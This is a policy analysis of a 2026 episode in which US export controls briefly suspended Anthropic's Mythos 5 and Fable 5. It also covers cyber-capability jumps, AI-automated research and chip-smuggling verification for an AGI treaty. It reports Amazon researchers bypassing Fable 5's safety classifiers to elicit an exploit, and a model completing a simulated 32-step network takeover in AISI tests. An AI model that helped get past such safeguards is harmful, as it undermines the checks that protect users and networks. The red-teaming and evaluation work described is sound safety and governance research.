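On 2 June the White House issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government before the release of new models. A week later Anthropic released a successor in two versions built on the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, mainly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests.

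At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not detail the concern behind the order. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

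A report from Amazon had prompted the order (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this was dangerous. The company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had a stake in that result, but it named the models it tested.

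The legal basis was weak. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where an export might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick used the regulation to cover every foreigner in the world, which had no precedent.

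It was also doubtful whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights. The department had advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The department could argue that distillation makes access a transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners in the United States exempts software in the form that computers run, even though a patient expert can reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to annul the order.

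The government then eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, but the restrictions on Fable 5 remained, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted both controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return the company promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future models and report malicious activity. Frenkel and Swanson add in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

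### Whether there was a jump

The best outside evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI built a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network had no human defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result applies to small and poorly protected systems.

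AISI later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. Capabilities can therefore jump when a developer updates an existing model, even if it releases no new product.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* finds that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, but leaves open whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed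 all six every time, so the test was too easy to show how large the jump was.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well models write exploits. It puts Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The 21 organisations that Epoch tracked disclosed many more serious flaws after the launch, and in May the number was 262 per cent above the 2025 level, but Anthropic's subsidies also paid for much more searching. In curl, a code library that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

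Progress looks much steadier on Epoch's general index, which combines many kinds of tests. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 to 15 for the trend since 2024. An average over thirteen months could still hide a jump in the middle if slower progress followed it.

Anthropic did see a bend at the time in its own version of the index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's test report, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen earlier model and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which model marked the break. Most of the tests were too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes its score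 uncertain. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* treats the bend as a possible sign of lasting acceleration, but later scores on Epoch's index offer little support for that. The evidence for a jump is strong for writing exploits, weaker for finding flaws, and doubtful for general ability.

### How a jump would strain an agreement

Negotiators write limits against the dangers they know about. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview to attack computers. Carlini and colleagues say that its skill at doing so came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work alone. A treaty that banned training for cyberattacks would not have prevented this. Tests of the previous model, Opus 4.6, would have given little warning, since it almost never wrote a working exploit by itself.

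Most enforcement also happens during training, when inspectors can watch for long runs, so it doesn't help once a model is finished. The owner can copy the weights in hours and run as many copies as it has chips for. In AISI's simulated attack, Mythos Preview got further the more computation it could use, up to the largest amount AISI tried. If the model already has the forbidden capability, the breakout time is close to zero, and no plausible detection and response would be fast enough to satisfy the timing condition.

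A jump also makes cheating more attractive to the leader. Suppose a state gains G if it breaks the agreement and succeeds, loses L if the others stop it, and expects them to stop it with probability p. Cheating pays when

(1 − p)G > pL,

so deterrence requires p to exceed G/(G + L). If G and L are equal, the others need a better than even chance of stopping the violation. If a jump makes the prize four times as large, they need more than 80 per cent. The same jump lowers p, because the leader has less work left to do before it is too late to stop.

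Rivals can make this calculation too. They may conclude that it is safer to sabotage the model or break the agreement themselves while the model is still in a few data centres than to wait until its owner has used it. The US response would not have reassured them, because a foreign government could reasonably see it as the United States keeping the capability for itself. The June order divided users by nationality, and the approval of 26 June restored Mythos 5 first to American organisations that run critical infrastructure. The lead was short in this case, which weakens both temptations. GPT-5.5 soon matched the first Mythos result on the 32-step attack, with 3 successes in 10.

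Finally, a jump leaves officials little time to establish the facts. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick acted within three days of the release, and the government then took another eighteen days to examine the problem and lift the controls. An unnecessary order against an American company can be withdrawn with little harm, but a mistaken accusation against another state might lead it to leave the agreement.

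### AI that speeds up AI research

Mythos Preview was at most about a year ahead of the cyber trend. Much larger jumps could follow if AI systems took over AI research, because each improvement would speed up the search for the next. Scher and colleagues think this feedback loop could lead to substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033.

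Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached its threshold for automated research, though *Overview*, from the same outside summary, notes that the company was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. Anthropic attributed the bend in its index to human researchers. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes a staff survey in which one of 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Another four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools.

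Anthropic says automation has since gone much further. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research work under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and it had a commercial reason to want a high number.

A simple formula shows why a figure like this can rise quickly while the pace of research hardly changes. If AI takes over a share a of the work and does it s times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

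1 / ((1 − a) + a/s).

Even if AI did its 26 per cent share of the work instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, because people would still need as long as before for the remaining 74 per cent. To double the pace, AI would need a share of at least 50 per cent. The same increase in share adds much more speed when the share is already high. Going from 26 to 31 per cent raises the maximum speed-up from 1.35 to 1.45 times, whereas going from 90 to 95 per cent raises it from 10 to 20 times. Inspectors who tracked the share would see it climb steadily and could still be surprised by the pace of research.

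The formula treats research as a fixed list of tasks done in sequence, so its estimate could be too high or too low. Thousands of copies of a model could try ideas that no human team would have time for. But people have to check the results, and experiments take computing time no matter how quickly they are designed. An agreement that caps experiments would keep the computing bottleneck in place, which is a good argument for capping them before research is automated. At ten times the present pace, seven months of progress would take three weeks, only slightly longer than the controls on Fable 5 lasted.

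### What the safeguards would have done

**A margin below the danger level.** The MIRI draft would have prevented the episode, because it sets a training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120B, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2025, took about five times that much to train, and Mythos Preview almost certainly took more. The drafts with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP might have allowed it.

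The measurements suggest how wide a margin an agreement that limits capability directly would need. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model seven months ahead of trend handles tasks about 2.8 times as long as expected. Parties that wanted no model to manage an eight-hour attack would have had to stop at models that manage just under three hours, or about 70 minutes to allow for the upper end of Epoch's interval, 13 months. This combines two different measures, so it is only a rough guide. With such a margin, defenders would not have had Mythos Preview either, and would have had to find the same flaws with weaker tools. Andrea Miotti, co-author of one of the drafts with a higher ceiling, uses the episode in Persuasion to argue for a complete ban on superintelligence. He thinks that tests before release and export controls are far from enough to address the danger.

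Governments could agree in advance on what would trigger an intervention. Anthropic has proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is. It rates how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on added ability, and a trigger based on the scale would probably not have led to the June order. Governments should be wary of a scale written by the companies it would judge, but no shared standard existed when Lutnick had to decide.

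The April model would have been a better case for a trigger. Governments could have agreed beforehand that the first model to complete the 32-step attack would go through a review before anyone outside its developer used it. They would have had to specify the model version, the number of attempts and the computing budget for the test. AISI's results changed with the version and would have changed with the budget too. A trigger like this also works only for dangers that somebody has thought to test for.

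The June order was in effect a temporary emergency limit, and it gave the government time to examine Amazon's report. But it had faults that planning could have avoided. Nobody had prepared a list of users who should keep access, so organisations using Mythos 5 to protect their own systems lost it for two weeks. The order's doubtful legal basis also led to a lawsuit within eleven days.

The MIRI draft's thirty-day emergency power would have outlasted the eighteen days of controls. But it applies to training thresholds, and changing those would not have restricted a model that already existed. The power would have to extend to running a named model. To last, it would also have to bind more than one country, since Scher and colleagues expect a pause by the United States alone to gain only about six months.

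**Controls on running models.** In practice, the response relied mostly on these controls. From April, Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview. After Amazon's report, it trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic could do this quickly because it controlled the running model and customers never held a copy. It doubts that any safeguard can stop every bypass, so an agreement that relied on classifiers would have to tolerate some failures.

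A state that meant to misuse its own model would leave the classifier out. Other parties would then need intrusive checks on how the model is used. The MIRI draft does not include such checks, and no government accepted anything similar during the Mythos episode.

All controls on how a model is used depend on nobody stealing its weights. A thief could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers or account checks, and the June order would have had no effect on that copy. Weights get harder to protect as a model spreads, and partners could reach Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. A model that is good at breaking into networks also makes it easier for whoever has it to steal other models' weights.

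The law was also weakest on model weights. Weights fit the ordinary idea of an export much better than answers sent over the internet do, and the Biden administration wrote a rule to control them in January 2025. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May, so Lutnick could not use it when he needed authority over Anthropic's models a year later.

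## US chip export controls: smuggling, Chinese production and the Taiwan risk

Lutnick's department had much firmer authority over chips than over models. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and these controls are the closest test so far of whether governments can keep chips from a determined state. They are harder to enforce than a treaty would be in one respect, because China never agreed to them and has no duty to help. But the standard for success is lower, since export controls succeed if Chinese developers stay well behind, whereas an AGI agreement fails if one state hides enough chips for a single forbidden training run.

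### How the rules changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has revised the rules many times. The table lists the main changes. Its sources are two BIS rules, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), and two law firm summaries, Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

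| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and on the equipment for making them | tighter |
| October 2023 | Revision that reinforces both | tighter |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | tighter |
| January 2025 | Checks by chip plants on their customers; a worldwide licensing system (the "AI Diffusion Rule") | tighter |
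| May 2025 | Announcement that the government will not enforce the worldwide system | looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 instead of a presumption of refusal | looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, and for exports to five more countries | tighter |

A government can weaken a control without anyone evading it, as the United States did with Nvidia's H200, a chip that calculates about as fast as the H100 and has more memory. In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The subsequent rule capped shipments at half the quantity sold to US customers and required testing in the United States before export, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200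 shipments to China* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent alone received permission to buy more than 400,000 of the chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. That is about three fifths of the best estimate of all the chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

The government was supposed to screen the buyers, but Cybernews reports that New York Times reporters found an empty building at the listed address of one approved company, New Matrix. Company records tied its owners to an investment firm under US restrictions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

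Beijing itself then held back most of the chips, because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). By November several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 each, and some 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so if the 600,000 figure is right, Chinese developers needed only a Chinese import permit to get nearly as many chips as all the smuggling had brought them. But the figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter to October, which would pay for about 64,000 chips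 at the price in mainland China a year earlier.

On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped the shipments to China, without explaining why (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). Three days later Trump said that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and could accept none going at all (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). That same week he had suggested selling China Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Selling China only older chips makes sense if the aim is to stay ahead, but much less sense if the aim is to limit total compute, because older chips also add to the total.

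The controls have also become part of a wider bargain with China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China supplied critical minerals. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) places the November rule in a dispute within the administration over overseas chip sales. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Lutnick's department then had to issue it.

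Chinese companies also buy chips that fall just under the limits. 80,000 Hours says that in 2026 they bought more than a million graphics cards, normally used for games and design, for AI. Reuters has reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of one such card, with a combined list price above $35 billion. A limit on the performance of a single chip encourages this, because a buyer can partly make up for weaker chips by buying more of them.

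### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the diverted or missing chips that appear in indictments and investigative reporting, and finds nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Since much smuggling goes undetected, its median estimate is higher, at 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total compute, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The lower end is close to the documented total, while the upper end depends on how much smuggling one thinks investigators have missed.

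Trade records also provide evidence of possible smuggling. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but differences in how the two customs services classify goods could too, which is why the analysis calls the data only "consistent with" smuggling.

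Court cases cover a small part of the smuggling. In a case that US prosecutors announced in December 2025, smugglers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips, according to 80,000 Hours. At $37,500 each, that would be roughly 4,300 chips, or less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had misled suppliers about where servers would end up.

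Investigations are also slow. In 2024 the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, on suspicion that foreign companies were diverting chips to China. In November 2026 the matter was still unresolved, and House Democrats were seeking records on whether officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A two-year investigation would be too slow to enforce a treaty, because the illustrative breakout in the first section took 147 days.

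Transit countries can do a lot to limit smuggling. After the US threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government required permits for exporting them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Some of that trade may have moved elsewhere. The November rule requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion in all five.

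Even the low estimate, 290,000 H100-equivalents, is large for the purposes of a treaty. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, that many chips in one project could perform 10^26 FLOP in four days. This overstates the present danger, because the smuggled chips are presumably spread among many buyers who use them for ordinary business. But a government that controls its companies could gather the chips into one project.

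### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on American chips by renting them outside China. 80,000 Hours considers this the biggest route to American chips. Most of the rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, but ByteDance also runs a cluster in Norway, and Tencent has a deal with the American company Oracle. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

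King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be increasing China's AI compute by more than 60 per cent. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented chips would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent. The two rental figures are compatible, since a 60 per cent increase would make up 37.5 per cent of the new total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total compute, including rented chips, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The 90 per cent range, from 1.8 to 4.8 million, is wider than the estimate itself.

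Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If the data centre won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their operator later starts to serve such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

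The permitted amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This limit is strict for a rule meant to slow China's leading developers, but generous by the standard of the MIRI draft, because 750 H100s would exceed the draft's 10^24 FLOP ceiling in about 16 days. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or videos, although a company could use the same chips to train a language model, and only someone who can see what the chips are running would know. Officials will judge licence applications case by case (Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026)), which leaves them the same discretion they had over the H200.

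### What a treaty with China would change

Many of these gaps would be easier to close if China were a party, because both governments would be checking chips. The table assumes an agreement like the MIRI draft, with every large cluster in a monitored facility.

| Gap in the export controls | With China as a party | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A government relaxes its own rules | Both founding members must consent to a lasting change | Both could relax the limit together |
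| Companies buy chips just under the limit | Inspectors count the total performance of a cluster | Cards that the definition of an AI chip leaves out |
| Smugglers bring chips into China | Chinese customs must record and report imports | A government that decides to cheat could help the smugglers |
| Companies rent chips abroad | Inspectors check the work, whoever the customer is | Data centres in countries outside the agreement |
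| Smuggled chips are already in China | Their owners must declare them | Nobody has a full count to compare with the declaration |

The last gap would be the most troublesome in the first months. Suppose China declared 500,000 smuggled chips and the true number was Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000. The declaration would fall well inside the published interval, so American analysts would have no strong reason to doubt it. The 160,000 undeclared chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week. Inspectors would have to find them by other means, which the next section covers.

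Owners of smuggled chips would also need a reason to declare them. Under present US law, doing so may mean admitting to a part in a crime and exposing the supplier. An amnesty for chips declared by the deadline would remove that obstacle. It would reward past smugglers, but for a treaty, locating the chips is more important than punishing the people who moved them.

### The companies that every AI chip depends on

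AI chips depend on TSMC's processors and ASML's lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. They also depend on high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which very few companies supply. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory, which consists of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it from idling. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins the processor to this memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at comparable scale or quality.

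Inspectors at these plants could count chips before anyone relabelled or diverted them, and BIS already uses the plants as a checkpoint to some extent. Its January 2025 rule required fabrication plants and packaging companies to check their customers, and the plants must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips unless evidence shows otherwise. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption for chips whose designers it has not approved. A front company that orders chips under another name would therefore have to deceive the plant as well as the customs service.

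### Chinese production

China has a strong reason to build its own chip supply chain, and each new American restriction strengthens that reason. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 per cent after the November announcement. Trump has argued that if Americans don't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves."

So far China makes few AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. According to Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or about 1 to 2 per cent of the 6.89 million it expects from the United States. This share is lower than Epoch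 AI's partly because it compares Huawei with the whole American industry.

Memory is the tightest constraint on Chinese AI chip production. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei used Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggled parts or slower substitutes for the rest. But Chinese manufacturers are expanding, and CXMT, China's main producer of the ordinary memory that is stacked to make high-bandwidth memory, aims for 30 per cent of the world market by 2030 (Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*).

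Lithography will probably take longer. ASML has not been able to sell EUV machines to China since 2019, so Chinese plants use older machines, which make decent chips but not the best ones. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first one.

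A B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so Huawei's output for 2026 comes to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips worked together as well as Nvidia's, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in three to eight days. They would probably take longer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* noted of an earlier generation that many units were defective and that the supply was split among many developers. Still, while 1 or 2 per cent of American output makes a negligible difference to the race, that much compute outside an agreement would be a serious enforcement problem.

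A second supply chain would also change who can stop production. At present, the United States and its partners could cut off new chips by closing plants at home or in friendly countries. Once China can make its own lithography machines, memory and processors, only China will be able to halt that production, and inspectors will need access to its plants to count their output. However, because every chokepoint is now in the United States or a friendly country, Beijing could reasonably see an agreement that froze the supply chain as a permanent American veto over Chinese industry. China might be more willing to sign once it had its own production, even though the agreement would then be harder to enforce.

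Secret chip factories are less of a worry. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could hide a frontier chip factory today because it would be too large and complex. If efficiency gains let a violator use simpler chips, a hidden factory would become more practical, but it would still be easier to find than the small data centre that used its chips.

### A blockade of Taiwan or a war over it

TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. At the November 2026 summit, Xi urged the United States to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in relations (The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*). A conflict there would disrupt the chip supply and set the two most important parties to an AGI agreement against each other.

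A blockade of Taiwan might leave its chip plants intact but short of fuel, chemicals and spare parts, and unable to ship what they made. Production might recover within months of a settlement. A war could destroy the plants or scatter the engineers who run them, and rebuilding would take years. Either would cut the world's supply of new advanced processors by up to nine tenths, leaving South Korean memory makers with few processors to sell memory for.

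This supply shock would slow AI development and hurt China as well. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, and TSMC makes chips such as the H200 in Taiwan (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). But China's relative position in new production would improve. According to Institute for Progress figures, the United States makes 43 to 111 times as much AI compute as Huawei. If American output fell by 90 per cent and Huawei's stayed the same, that ratio would fall to between 4 and 11. It is doubtful that Huawei could maintain its output, though, because it depends on foreign memory.

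A shortage of new chips doesn't weaken enforcement by itself. Inspectors would have fewer chips to track, and a state that had planned to buy chips for a forbidden training run could not do so. But the shortage would not slow a covert project that already had its hardware. A training run on the 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents in the first section would still take 117 days.

Installed chips would become more valuable, which would weaken enforcement. No faster generation would arrive to make hidden chips obsolete, and owners would have more to gain by keeping chips off the register or removing them from monitored sites. Scarcity has already raised prices in mainland China, where by the end of October 2026 sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA.

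The loss of cooperation would probably do the most damage. The MIRI draft's council acts by consensus, and two countries at war over Taiwan would agree on very little. Inspectors would leave or lose access, a problem that a later section examines for nuclear plants. In the timing condition, the times needed to confirm a violation and to decide on a response would then have no upper limit. Both governments would also have a new motive to cheat, because each would fear that the other was using AI to win the war.

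After a blockade of Taiwan, every large economy would eventually want chip plants on its own soil. Projects like TSMC's plant in Arizona, which already makes chips, would become urgent national priorities. The MIRI draft would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not track. Governments that had just lost their supply would be reluctant to accept that, particularly if the inspectors came from a country they blamed for the loss. After some years, more countries would have chip plants, some of them outside the agreement, and inspecting the few sites used to track new chips today would no longer be enough.

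### Registries, location checks and equipment tracking

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following the chips from the factory over relying on a search for secret data centres. A registry would list each chip with its owner and location, and inspectors would visit a random sample. If a fraction m of the listed chips is missing, the chance that a sample of n chips reveals at least one gap is

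1 − (1 − m)^n.

If 1 per cent of the chips on a registry are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, however long the registry is. The relabelling case shows that inspectors would have to identify a chip by something harder to change than its label. Sampling cannot reveal chips that were never registered, so a registry works much better for new chips than for existing ones.

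Governments have started to collect some of the data. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. American companies exempt from the new licences in the five countries must report to BIS every month. Such reports could become the basis for a registry, but they go to separate governments, and no one else can check them.

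A remote location check measures how quickly a chip answers servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it and cannot be in mainland China. Each chip proves its identity with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart regard protecting that key as the main problem, because anyone who extracts it could make another device answer in the chip's place. They think inspectors with cameras could begin counting chips at once, while the remote method would probably need better security on new chips or an added processor. In the United States, the Chip Security Act, one of several bills listed in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, would require location checks on exported chips. These checks would help against smuggling but not renting, because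 a chip in Malaysia gives the same answer whoever is using it.

Tracking chipmaking machines would give earlier warning. A new plant for advanced processors needs EUV machines from ASML and relies on the company's engineers and spare parts to keep them running, so a government would find it hard to build such a plant unnoticed or run it for long without ASML. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking both the machines and chips as the compute needed for a violation falls. Tracking the machines would be less useful for older ones already in Chinese plants, and would fail for those China builds itself.

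Inspectors who monitor several points in the supply chain can compare the figures. Suppose the three memory makers report selling 6 million memory stacks for a chip that uses six of them, enough for a million chips. If 5 per cent are lost to defects, the packaging plants should report 950,000 finished chips. If they report 900,000, inspectors can ask about the missing 50,000 before those chips have done much training. The comparison depends on honest figures for defects, which manufacturers guard closely. A cheating company would also have to make its false numbers match those of suppliers in other countries, which is difficult unless the whole supply chain is in one country.

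A war over Taiwan would end most of these checks inside China. Remote location checks could continue for a while, but a government can disconnect its chips, and the other side would learn only that the chips had stopped responding. ASML's factory in the Netherlands, and probably the memory plants in South Korea, would remain open to inspection. Governments could keep limiting the supply of new chips to China even after losing track of those already there.

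## Hidden data centres and training split across small sites

If chips never entered a registry, inspectors can find them only through the building that houses them or the people who know about it. The largest data centres are easy to spot because they use as much electricity as a small city and their cooling equipment stands outdoors. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. Newer training methods also let a developer spread one training run over many small sites, none of which would attract much attention alone.

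### How small a facility inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten define a measure's "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold at which the measure stops working. Tracking new chips has no clear breaking point, but the search for hidden facilities does. The table compares four facility sizes using their figures, except for the power of the largest, which is calculated as ten times that of the next largest.

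| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | no separate estimate |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | roughly 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

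Cooling equipment can reveal a hidden data centre, but smaller sites are harder to detect this way. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment that normally serves much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and can use a kind of air conditioning found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings.

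Electricity use is less distinctive. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines (the US government has identified 137 such mines). A 0.1 MW site would have to be picked out from millions of American businesses. Power records are still useful as a second check, because a building that looks normal from above may use far too much electricity for its apparent purpose. However, inspectors need the utility's cooperation to see these records, while they can get satellite images without anyone's permission.

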